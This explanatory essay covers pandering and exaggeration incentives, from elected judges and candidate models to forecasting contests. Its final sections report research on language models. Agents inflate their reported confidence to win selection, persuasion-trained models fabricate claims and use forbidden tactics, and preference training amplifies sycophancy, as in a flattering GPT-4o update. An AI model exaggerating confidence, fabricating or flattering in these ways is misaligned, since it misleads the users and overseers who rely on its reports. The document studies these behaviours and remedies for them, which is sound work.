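Elected judges offer a good test because the same judge decides similar cases throughout a term as the next election gets closer. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004) analyzes 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Judges there face a retention vote every ten years, with no opponent, and rarely lose.

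Sentences nevertheless became longer as the vote approached. Huber and Gordon estimate that a judge on the eve of the vote wanted to impose 2.9 to 4.3 months more than a judge at the start of a term, after accounting for the crime, the defendant and the state's sentencing guidelines. The median sentence was about 12 months. The lowest estimate compares each judge's sentences at different times, which removes any lasting difference between lenient and harsh judges. The estimated effect across all the cases totals between 1,818 and 2,705 extra years in prison, after accounting for legal limits on sentences.

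Huber and Gordon's explanation is that voters know very little about judges, so one publicized case can decide a vote, and that voters hear more about sentences that look too short than too long. A freed prisoner who commits another crime makes the news, but a prisoner held a year too long usually doesn't.

Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. The effect was largest in liberal districts. If elections were bringing lenient judges into line with a harsher public, it should have been largest in conservative districts, where judges would have furthest to move. Even the harshest judges became harsher, by an estimated 2.5 to 2.8 months. They should have become more lenient if elections pulled judges toward local opinion from both sides, with the average rising only because lenient judges outnumbered harsh ones.

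The comparison between districts is the weakest part of the evidence. A simple version of the analysis implied that judges in conservative districts became more lenient before elections. Huber and Gordon attribute this to assuming a linear relationship, and a more flexible version found no clear effect in moderate or conservative districts. That fits their theory better than greater leniency would, but it leaves open whether elections change sentences much outside liberal districts.

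The evidence against the remaining alternative explanations is stronger. Judges might become harsher with experience, but a smaller effect, of between 1.5 and 2.35 months, remains after accounting for years on the bench. Prosecutors' own elections can't explain the pattern, because prosecutors serve four-year terms and judges in the same district face the voters in different years. The effect also remained in Philadelphia, where courts assign serious cases largely at random after a judge's first few years.

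Researchers have found similar cycles in Kansas, Washington and North Carolina, though each study covers a single state. The type of election may also affect what kind of judge is chosen. Berdejo and Yuchtman (2012) describe a study of Kansas in which Claire Lim attributed differences between counties with partisan elections and those with referendums partly to the judges' own preferences and partly to the effect of elections on their behavior.

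Longer sentences before an election could mean that judges are too harsh late in their terms or too lenient early on, as Huber and Gordon acknowledge. In the 1990s, about 85% of Americans said in the General Social Survey that local courts were not harsh enough, so judges who became harsher were moving toward public opinion. But that opinion seems to depend on what people have read. In an experiment by Julian Roberts and a colleague, almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one. Far fewer of those who read a fuller account of the court proceedings thought the sentence was too lenient. Judges therefore seem to be responding to a view that better information would change, which makes pandering a more likely description than democratic control.

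### What elections are for

The argument for accountability is that officials may otherwise serve themselves. Elections can remove officials who do this, or deter them from doing it. In Maskin and Tirole's model, elections tend not to do both at once. If officials do as they like, their choices give voters some evidence about whom to remove. If fear of exposure makes every official choose the right policy, voters get good decisions but can't tell which officials would make them without the threat.

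Evidence from elected officials is often open to both readings. Maskin and Tirole cite Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, who found that household electricity is cheaper in US states that elect their regulators. Elected regulators may be resisting industry pressure, or they may be keeping bills down at the expense of investment that customers can't see.

Abolishing elections might not remove the incentive to pander. Huber and Gordon point out that judges could behave the same way before a review by a governor or a commission. Only an official who faces no such review loses that incentive, and that official also loses the incentive to avoid exposure.

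### Seeing actions and seeing outcomes

An evaluator can do worse by watching an agent's actions more closely if the evaluator has a strong view of what a good agent would do and can't yet check the result. Seeing outcomes helps when they arrive before the evaluator chooses and are good evidence of whether the agent was right.

In the example of policies A and B, suppose voters see the outcome with probability q but never learn which policy the incumbent chose. The incumbent can now improve the chance of re-election only by being right, so follows the signal for any q above zero. Voters lose little by not seeing the policy, because in the pandering equilibrium they could learn nothing about competence from the policy alone. An investor can similarly judge a fund manager on returns without looking at each trade. Andrea Prat showed in 2005 that an evaluator can be worse off seeing an agent's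 actions as well as the outcomes, and *Motivating Careerists* (Liu, 2026) builds on that result.

Voters may watch the wrong things. *When the light shines too much* models how voters divide their attention, and in the model, paying more attention to politicians' actions increases pandering. Devdariani finds that when checking results takes effort, voters generally check more after an unpopular policy. This can encourage honesty, but it can also lead an incumbent with a comfortable lead to choose the popular policy just to avoid attention.

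Unreliable news coverage can also make pandering worse. In a 2010 model by Scott Ashworth and Shotts, which Snyder describes, voters keep an incumbent who chose a popular policy unless the media prove it wrong, but keep one who chose an unpopular policy only if the media prove it right. An honest but fallible press may criticize a good unpopular policy by mistake, and a politician who fears this may choose the popular one. A press that criticizes the government only when the evidence is overwhelming can sometimes do better, because it leaves politicians freer to do what they think is right.

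In Maskin and Tirole's *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, officials spend money on interest groups to show that they share those groups' concerns. Elected officials run a larger deficit than unelected officials would if voters can't see how this spending affects it. When voters can see the effect but don't know how inclined an official is to spend, the official may become more careful with money.

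Voters can usually see which policy a government has chosen, but they may not see how much effort goes into carrying it out. Liu studies a reform that fails if it doesn't suit local conditions and otherwise succeeds with probability e, the official's effort. That effort lowers the official's payoff by e²/λ. For an aligned official, success is worth v and failure −v. If re-election doesn't depend on success, the official's best effort on a suitable reform is λv. If voters re-elect only after a success, and re-election is worth R, it is λ(v + R/2). With v = 1, R = 1 and λ = 0.4, making re-election depend on success raises a suitable reform's chance of success from 40% to 60%.

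Voters can't credibly promise this reward if they watch the work too closely. An official who visibly works hard may convince them that she is on their side, and they will want to keep her even if the reform fails, so she needs to do only enough to convince them. Liu finds that voters are always worst off when they see neither effort nor results, but that seeing results alone can be better than seeing both.

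## When does winning reward exaggeration?

Most of the incumbents and advisers in the last section gained by moving toward what evaluators already believed. Competition can create the opposite incentive. If a rival is also informed, or if only the best of many forecasters wins a prize, a candidate may do better by anti-pandering, which means shifting a proposal or report away from evaluators' prior belief, beyond the candidate's own best estimate.

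### Two informed candidates

*Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (Navin Kartik, Francesco Squintani and Katrin Tinn, 2012, last revised August 2026) adds private signals to the Hotelling–Downs model. Two candidates, who care only about winning, each see a signal about which policy would be best for voters, then propose platforms at the same time. A single voter, representing the median of the electorate, works out what both platforms reveal about the signals, then elects whoever seems to offer the better policy. The winner carries out the platform they proposed.

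Suppose the best policy is an unknown number θ. The voter's prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Each candidate's signal is θ plus an independent normal error with variance 1. The voter loses the squared distance between θ and the policy the winner carries out. A candidate with signal s should estimate θ at s/2, because the signal and the prior are equally informative. Someone who knew both signals would estimate θ at (s₁ + s₂)/3, weighting the two signals and the prior equally.

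If the signals are 3 and 1, honest candidates propose 1.5 and 0.5. The voter infers the signals from these platforms and estimates θ at 1.33, which is closer to 1.5, so the more extreme candidate wins. The same happens for any pair of signals of different sizes. Each candidate gives the prior half the weight, while a voter who has learned both signals gives it only a third, so honest platforms are on average too close to the prior mean.

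A candidate who expects an honest rival therefore gains by proposing more than s/2. The incentive disappears when both propose 2s/3. The platforms are then 2 and 0.67, and the voter is indifferent because the voter's estimate of 1.33 lies halfway between them. This holds for every pair of signals, so a candidate who exaggerates further gains nothing. A platform of 2s/3 would be the best estimate if the rival had seen the same signal, but a candidate should expect the rival's signal to be only half as large.

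In this equilibrium, the voter learns both signals exactly and would like a policy of 1.33, but has to choose between 2 and 0.67 because neither candidate knew the other's signal when choosing a platform.

There is also an equilibrium in which both candidates ignore their signals and propose 0. And if one candidate is much better informed, the other may pander. For example, when the better-informed candidate's signal is four times as precise as the rival's, that candidate proposes 4s/3 in the corresponding equilibrium instead of the honest 4s/5, and the rival proposes s/3 instead of the honest s/2.

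### Why two signals are worth no more than one

Donald Wittman argued in 1989 that competition serves voters well because politicians can win office by informing them. But Kartik and colleagues show that, under two conditions, voters do no better in equilibrium than they would by making the best use of one candidate's information.

One condition is that the candidates play a constant-sum game, as they do if they care only about winning. Their chances of winning always add up to 1, so one can gain only at the other's expense, and their signals don't directly affect how much they value winning.

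The other condition, completeness, requires each candidate's signal to be sufficiently informative about the other's. Take any bounded function g of the rival's signal. If the expected value of g is zero given every signal the candidate might have, then g itself must be zero for every signal the rival might have. (Strictly, both statements can ignore signals that have probability zero.)

Suppose signals are either high or low, and each candidate has a 58% chance of seeing the same one as the rival. For g to average zero given either signal,

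0.58 g(high) + 0.42 g(low) = 0

0.42 g(high) + 0.58 g(low) = 0

and the only solution is that both values are zero. If the signals were independent and each was equally likely, all four weights would be 0.5. Setting g(high) to 1 and g(low) to −1 would then satisfy both equations, and completeness would fail. Signals about the same fact are usually related, and the normal signals above satisfy the condition.

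A candidate could ignore their signal and pick a platform at random, using each one as often as they use it in equilibrium. No platform gives the rival a better chance of winning against this mixture than the rival already has, or the rival would switch to it. The mixture therefore guarantees the candidate at least their equilibrium chance of winning, whatever their signal implies about the rival, so no signal can leave them with less. Their chances across all signals average to this same figure, so no signal can give them more. Every platform in the mixture therefore wins equally often on average, whichever signal the candidate has.

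For a given platform, let g be its chance of winning against a rival with a particular signal, minus the candidate's equilibrium chance of winning. We have just seen that g averages zero given each signal the candidate might have. By completeness, g must then be zero for every signal the rival might have. If each signal leads to a single platform, the chance of winning can't depend on which of their equilibrium platforms the two candidates propose.

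So either the same candidate always wins, or each wins with some fixed probability regardless of the platforms. The second case is possible only if the voter is always indifferent. In both cases, the voter does exactly as well as by always electing one particular candidate, whose platform can reflect only that candidate's signal. This limit holds even if the voter can commit in advance to a rule for choosing, but it can fail without completeness. Kartik and colleagues construct an example with independent signals in which the voter always gets the best policy.

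The table compares outcomes in the normal example. Welfare is minus the voter's expected loss, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| What the candidates do | Equilibrium? | Voter's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Both ignore their signals and propose 0 | Yes | −1 |
| Both exaggerate, proposing 2s/3 | Yes | −5/9, or about −0.56 |
| One proposes s/2 and always wins | Yes, and the best one | −1/2 |
| Both honestly propose s/2 and the more extreme one wins | No | About −0.41 |
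| Both pander by the right amount and the more extreme one wins | No | About −0.39 |
| The winner's policy uses both signals | No | −1/3 |

In the best equilibrium, the losing candidate can propose 0 if the voter would ignore any other proposal from them. They can also propose their whole signal, s, which exaggerates so much that the voter never prefers it.

The table also shows that some pandering would help the voter. When both candidates are honest, the one with the more extreme signal wins, so winning is evidence that the rival's signal was more moderate. A candidate who allowed for this would propose the best estimate assuming that the rival's signal was no larger than their own, which is about 1.41 instead of 1.5 for a signal of 3, and about 0.37 instead of 0.5 for a signal of 1. But neither candidate would keep to such a platform, because the more extreme platform still wins.

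### Why a choice between two policies favors pandering

In 2003, Paul Heidhues and Johan Lagerlöf found that informed candidates may pander. Their model has only two policies, two possible states of the world and two signals.

In the last section's choice between policies A and B, everyone initially gives A a 0.6 probability of being right. Suppose each candidate's signal is right 70% of the time. If both candidates follow their signals and propose different policies, the signals cancel out, so the voter still gives A a 0.6 probability and elects the candidate who proposed it.

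A candidate whose signal points to B believes that B is right with probability 0.61, and that the rival's signal also points to B with probability 0.54. A candidate who proposes B can win only if the rival proposes it too and the candidate then wins the coin toss, a 27% chance. A candidate who proposes A wins outright if the rival proposes B, and half the time otherwise, a 77% chance. The candidate does better by proposing A even though B is probably right.

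In the normal example, two signals can differ and still move the voter's belief away from the prior. Signals of 3 and 1 both suggest that θ is above zero, and together they are stronger evidence of this than either is alone. A candidate can also respond to strong evidence by proposing a more extreme policy, which is impossible when A and B are the only choices.

Binary signals alone don't produce pandering. Suppose policy should match the share of patients a drug helps, and the voter initially expects this to be 25% (a Beta prior with parameters 1 and 3). Each candidate sees whether the drug helped one randomly chosen patient. An honest candidate proposes 40% if it did and 20% if it didn't. When the candidates see different results, the voter's estimate is 33%, which is closer to 40%, so the candidate with the more surprising result wins. In the equilibrium with exaggeration, the candidates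 instead propose 50% and 17%, which are equally far from 33%.

The range of possible truths and policies matters more. Allowing intermediate policies may not be enough to change the conclusions. According to Kartik and colleagues, Simon Loertscher kept two states and two signals but allowed a continuous range of policies, and reached conclusions similar to those of Heidhues and Lagerlöf when the signals were precise enough.

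These models also assume that voters have little information that candidates lack. Jean-François Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten gave the voters in Heidhues and Lagerlöf's model information of their own. If that information is precise enough, candidates reveal everything they know in some equilibria. Antony Millner, Hélène Ollivier and Leo Simon found that voters' confirmation bias can also reduce exaggeration in equilibrium.

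### What could raise the limit

If one candidate proposes first, the second can use the first one's information. In the normal example, the first candidate proposes s₁/2, the second infers s₁ from that proposal and proposes (s₁ + s₂)/3, and the voter always elects the second. Welfare rises to −1/3. But the first candidate always loses, so has no reason to prefer an honest proposal to any other. Kartik and colleagues note that there may also be an equilibrium in which the second candidate proposes the worst policy available and the voter always elects the first, which leaves voters no better off than before.

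When candidates care about policy as well as office, their game is no longer constant-sum, since both may prefer one result to another. If they care only a little about policy and there are finitely many signals and policies, the best that voters can achieve stays close to the original limit. A similar result holds for small policy concerns in the normal case if platforms rise with signals and don't grow too fast. Attila Ambrus, Volodymyr Baranovskyi and Aaron Kolb found that elections can combine more of the candidates' information when candidates care a great deal about policy and want roughly what the voter wants.

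The model also assumes that winners keep their promises. A review by François Pétry and Benoît Collette found that politicians have kept about 67% of their promises. The limit still holds when winners break some promises, because the candidates' contest is still constant-sum. If winners sometimes leave the existing policy in place, for example, voters still can't benefit from both signals and may not get the full benefit of one.

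The result applies to other contests in which two informed parties want opposite things. Suppose an arbitrator must decide which of two parties wins, and the parties can offer only claims that are equally easy to make whether true or false. Under the same conditions, the arbitrator's decision can't depend on what the parties know. The result doesn't cover evidence that the arbitrator can check, because a party may be unable to make the same case when the facts are different.

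### One prize for many forecasters

Forecasters can gain by exaggerating even in a contest where the outcome of the event determines who wins. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the best Brier score wins. If all ten report 0.6, they tie and each wins 10% of the time. If one of them reports 1.0 instead, that forecaster has the best score whenever the event happens and wins 60% of the time.

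The other forecasters have a reason to respond. In one equilibrium, six forecasters report 1 and the other four report 0, and each wins 10% of the time. A forecaster who switches sides wins less often, and one who reports anything in between can't win, because someone always has a perfect score. The ten reports average 0.6, though none of them is honest.

The average forecast stays accurate partly because of how the example is set up, but this may also happen elsewhere. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They add that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can take advantage of honest reports. When everyone reports 0 or 1, an organizer also loses information about how much to trust each individual.

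The incentive is slightly different when forecasters predict a quantity and the closest forecast wins. A forecaster can then gain by differing from the others, but not by being as extreme as possible. If three forecasters think that a number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and all report 0.5, each wins a third of the time. A forecaster who moves to just below 0.5 wins almost half the time, but one who moves to 0 wins only a quarter of the time.

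Economic forecasters may face a milder version of the same incentive, because the most accurate forecaster gets far more public attention than the second most accurate. According to *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (2015), a handbook chapter, a forecaster who exaggerates private information is less likely to win, but a win will be more visible because fewer others share it. Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. If clients judge how well informed forecasters are and expect honest reports, a forecaster may seem better informed by staying closer to the common expectation.

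Contestants do act on such incentives. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest run by the data-science site Kaggle to predict the results of the US college basketball tournament. He explained that he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues note that this hurts the organizer because the forecasts are less honest and the forecasters spend effort on predicting one another.

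Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that forecasters can still gain by exaggerating when a contest covers many events, though many people assume otherwise. Exaggeration makes a forecaster's total score more variable, which helps someone who is otherwise unlikely to win. A forecaster who is far ahead benefits from less variation and so gains by understating what they know, like a sports team that slows the game down to protect a lead.

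Suppose a contest has ten independent events. The favorite knows that each event has a 90% chance of going one way, while the only rival knows nothing and reports 0.5 every time. If the favorite honestly reports 0.9, four or more events going the other way means a loss, and three means a tie. If the favorite reports 0.7, it takes five or more to lose and four to tie. Reporting 0.7 therefore raises the favorite's chance of winning from 95.9% to 99.3%, even though it gives a worse expected score.

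Monroe and colleagues prove that with 32 or more such events, if the rivals are also close to honest, the favorite always does better by reporting 0.7 than by reporting anything within about 0.04 of 0.9. Adding events weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. In this example, an honest favorite wins more than 99.9% of the time with 32 events, so someone who finds strategizing even slightly burdensome might not bother.

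They also find that two forecasters in an ordinary contest will report almost honestly if both think they could win and both are sufficiently uncertain about the events and each other's reports. In a long contest, the better forecaster's lead can grow until the other has little chance of winning, so adding events does not reliably make reports honest.

Awarding the prize by lottery addresses the incentive to exaggerate. In the lottery described in the first section, each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with the difference between their score and the average score of the others. If ten forecasters believe an event has a probability of 0.6, one who reports 1.0 while the rest report honestly lowers their chance of winning from 10% to 8.4%.

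Subtracting other people's scores keeps honest reporting the best strategy, because nothing a forecaster reports can change the amount subtracted. Suppose the organizer instead made each forecaster's chance proportional to their score, dividing it by the total. If nine forecasters honestly report 0.6, each of them scores 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The total is smaller when the event doesn't happen, so an extra point raises a forecaster's chance more in that case. A tenth forecaster who also believes the probability is 0.6 therefore does best by reporting about 0.54.

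Making a contest honest means that a worse forecaster may win. Witkowski and colleagues prove that for one event and two forecasters, no honest rule can do better at picking the more accurate forecaster if it treats both alike, responds smoothly to their reports and always favors the more accurate one. They also show that under similar conditions, no honest contest can consistently favor the forecaster who is more accurate by the logarithmic score, a common proper scoring rule, because that score has no lower limit.

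### Language models competing for a place

A program that coordinates AI agents usually has to choose among their contributions before the outcome is known, whereas the organizer of a forecasting contest can wait. Zhou and colleagues study top-K selection, in which the program forwards only the K contributions with the highest reported confidence.

As the first section explained, an agent just below the cutoff may gain by exaggerating even if its payoff includes a Brier score. If selection is worth b and the score has weight η, exaggerating by d to get a place pays whenever

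b > ηd².

No finite weight on the penalty for exaggerating removes the incentive to exaggerate. The benefit of being selected stays the same however close the agent is to the cutoff, while the penalty shrinks toward zero as the exaggeration gets smaller.

The experiment with language models used 200 web-search queries. For each query, six agents competed for two places: two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent stated its confidence once before learning the payoff.

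When the stated payoff rewarded only selection, reported confidence rose by 0.218, enough to lift 95.8% of the agents that had started below the cutoff above it. They couldn't all be selected, because each query had only two places. When the payoff also included the Brier score, 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

These results show that models respond to payoffs described to them, but not that they would exaggerate unprompted. The incomplete response to the Brier score also doesn't mean that the score was strong enough. The researchers set both b and η to 1, which makes any exaggeration of less than 1 worthwhile if it secures a place. When a tool showed the models the expected payoff of each possible report, the crossing rate under the Brier score was 75.3%.

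Better calibration wouldn't solve this problem. In a simulation where a program chose the report with the highest payoff for each agent, DeepSeek's initial beliefs were the most accurate, but the reports chosen for it under the Brier score differed from those beliefs by an average of 0.668, compared with about 0.2 for the Qwen models. The researchers warn against concluding that DeepSeek is more strategic, because the difference also depends on how far each belief is from the cutoff, and an agent that correctly has little confidence in its contribution needs a larger change to reach it.

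The simplest fix, described in the first section, is for the platform to deduct the value of selection from the agent's payoff. Craig Boutilier proposed this method, called compensated proper scoring, in 2011.

Zhou and colleagues propose a stricter version, the audited pivot scoring mechanism, which keeps the deduction and the score and adds two payments. A selected agent earns the value of its place if its contribution proves right. It also pays an amount equal to how much more the other agents' contributions would have been worth, according to their own reports, if it hadn't taken part.

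Suppose there is one place, worth 1, and a rival reports 0.75. An agent that believes 0.60 can take the place by reporting 0.76. It expects to earn 0.60 from its contribution but pays 0.75 for displacing the rival, and its Brier score falls by about 0.03. It therefore loses about 0.18 in total by exaggerating. Under compensated scoring alone, it would lose only the 0.03.

The larger penalty matters when the platform misjudges what selection is worth. If the platform deducts 0.95 for a benefit worth 1, an agent still gains 0.05 from being selected. Under compensated scoring, any agent within about 0.22 of the cutoff then has a reason to exaggerate. In the one-place example, the additional payments reduce this range to about 0.05 but don't eliminate it.

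When models had the payoff tool and chose their own reports, both mechanisms worked well, and neither was better on every measure.

| | Brier score only | Compensated scoring | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between report and initial belief | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with the same selection as under honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |

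The case for audited pivot scoring, the more complicated mechanism, comes mainly from simulations with errors. With exact calculations, both mechanisms always led to the same selection as honest reports. With random errors in the calculated payoffs, compensated scoring led to the wrong selection 18.6% of the time, compared with 11.2% for audited pivot scoring. When the platform misjudged the value of selection by 5%, compensated scoring led to the right selection only about 15% of the time, and audited pivot scoring 46.5%. Both rates are low, which shows how much either method depends on the platform estimating that value accurately.

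Exaggeration also made the selected work worse. In another simulation, six specialist agents diagnosed database faults, and the platform selected two diagnoses to pass on. These met the benchmark's standard for success 62.7% of the time under the Brier score and 90.7% of the time under audited pivot scoring.

Both mechanisms need someone to find out whether contributions were right. The platform can save money by checking only a random sample and raising the payments for checked contributions so that the expected payoff stays the same. But if it checks each contribution with probability 10%, the variance of payments is 15 to 30 times as high, and more than half of all rounds include no checks. A risk-averse agent might not respond to such payments as the theory predicts.

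The proofs assume that agents are indifferent to risk, care only about the current round and don't collude. They also assume that each contribution is fixed before the agent reports its confidence. In practice an agent could change the contribution too, for example by making it look more convincing to whoever checks it.

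## What does training for an audience's choice do to a language model?

In the experiments on reported confidence, researchers told the models the payoff, and the models could change only the confidence they stated. Training for an audience's choice changes the work the model produces, even if the model has no information that anyone is choosing.

### How an audience's taste becomes a model's habit

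In the simplest version, a model writes two texts, an audience picks one, and developers train the model to write more like the winner. Suppose 10% of a model's sales pitches contain an unsupported claim, and a pitch with such a claim beats one without it 60% of the time. If the model writes two pitches, both contain a claim 1% of the time and exactly one does 18% of the time. The share of winning pitches with a claim is therefore

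0.01 + 0.18 × 0.6 = 11.8%.

If the model learns to reproduce the winners exactly and the process repeats, the share reaches 43% after ten rounds. In general, if a share p of texts have some trait, and they win a fraction w of comparisons with texts that don't, one round raises the share by

p(1 − p)(2w − 1).

A trait that loses more often than it wins becomes rarer. The formula doesn't depend on why a trait wins. Unsupported claims spread whether the audience likes the claims themselves or likes detailed pitches, which happen to contain more of them.

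Light training with a reward model changes the share of answers with a trait roughly in proportion to p(1 − p) times the gap between the average scores of answers with and without it, where p is the share before training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training.) The paper's remedy is to require that agreement not increase and, among the models that meet this requirement, find the one closest to what ordinary training would produce.

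In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. In existing preference data, they also found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, a result that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that preference training could make a model's answers more convincing without making them more accurate. People with only a few minutes to check the answers accepted more wrong ones after this training.

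### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on an audience's choices. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. They were told to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items.

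The audience was GPT-4o mini playing 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each item, the model being trained wrote two texts and the characters voted between them. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, used only the winning text and the reasoning that led to it. The other, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each character thought of the two texts.

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version and used GPT-4o to flag misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other tasks. The table shows the share of comparisons the trained model won and the share of texts flagged.

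| Task | Model and training | Win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, winners only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Sales | Llama, winners only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Qwen, winners only | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
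| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections | Llama, winners only | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media | Qwen, winners only | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139.2% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, winners only | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% | −14.7% |
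| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Populist language in the speeches also rose from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23.0% to about 25% for Llama. Posts encouraging unsafe behavior became slightly more common but stayed below 2%.

The relative changes look more dramatic than the absolute ones. Qwen's 57.1% increase in misrepresentation is about five more pitches in 1,024, and it came with almost no gain in sales. Llama gained much more in sales with a smaller relative increase in misrepresentation. On social media, Llama won more often while adding less disinformation than before. It had started with nearly five times Qwen's rate, and after text feedback the two rates were close, at 5.5% and 4.8%. The audience may have liked some invented detail, but less than Llama had been supplying, though El and Zou didn't test this.

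The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained on winners only and the second from Llama trained with text feedback. The 6.3% is also a lead of 6.3 percentage points over an even split, not an increase in the number of sales. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. The social media figures all come from Qwen trained with text feedback.

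The results also depend on what the checks counted. The disinformation check flagged only numbers that weren't in the source. It caught a post that gave a death toll of 80 where the article said at least 78, but it would miss a false statement without numbers. The populism check flagged phrases such as "the system is broken", which may be divisive without being false. People who labeled 100 examples themselves agreed with the automated checks on 88.

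El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often, but the side effects were less consistent, so the effect of training on honesty depended partly on the audience. Misrepresentation rose by 18.0% on average and populism by 19.3%, while election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

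The researchers also tested one trained model on real people. Participants compared product descriptions from the original Llama and the version trained with text feedback, and chose the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. The statistical test probably understates the uncertainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 products. The experiment also doesn't show whether people preferred the misleading descriptions, which were only a small fraction of the total.

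### Training harder for persuasion

Stronger training can have much larger effects. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. One model played the prosecutor, using only a fixed set of evidence. Another played a juror and stated a probability of conviction after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

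The smaller of the two main models raised a stubborn juror's probability from 10% to an average of 59% before training and 96% after it. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication also increased in two settings the researchers hadn't used for training, selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

The model that played the juror could be persuaded by fabrications when asked only how convinced it was, even though it found them afterward when asked to look for them.

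The prosecutor model may not have been able to detect its own fabrications. Fabrications from later in training were easier to detect, but the trained models had become worse at detecting them. Training the prosecutor to detect fabrications made it almost perfect at that task but barely reduced its use of misleading or coercive tactics. Describing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the benefit faded during training. The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a tactic was forbidden, then used it anyway.

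Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each kind of forbidden tactic, so using three kinds would cancel the largest possible gain from persuading the stubborn juror. This reduced the number of forbidden tactics per trial by 55% to 57%, while the rise in the juror's belief was still 26% to 27% larger than its starting level. Training first on honest examples from a stronger model improved both results. The models were still less persuasive than those trained for conviction alone, but logical argument, an honest method, was also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief.

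### More facts and more errors

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested persuasion on nearly 77,000 British adults, who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Another model, validated against professional fact-checkers, checked more than 466,000 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. With open models, this increased the chatbot's effect on opinions by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points and had no clear effect on persuasion.

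The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. But under this instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. People therefore heard roughly twice as many accurate claims and four times as many inaccurate ones.

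These results don't show that the false claims persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate ones made a conversation more persuasive. A model that supplies as many facts as it can may run out of accurate ones.

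Supplying more facts doesn't always make a model more persuasive, either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to other models. In their first experiment, it slightly increased the average persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, but reduced GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The tactic that best persuades an audience can therefore differ from model to model, and so can the errors that come with it.

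### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o after giving users' approval more weight in training. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

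The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The company said, as reported in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher weighted average as long as users' ratings have less than 40% of the weight. Above 40%, training favors the flattering answer.

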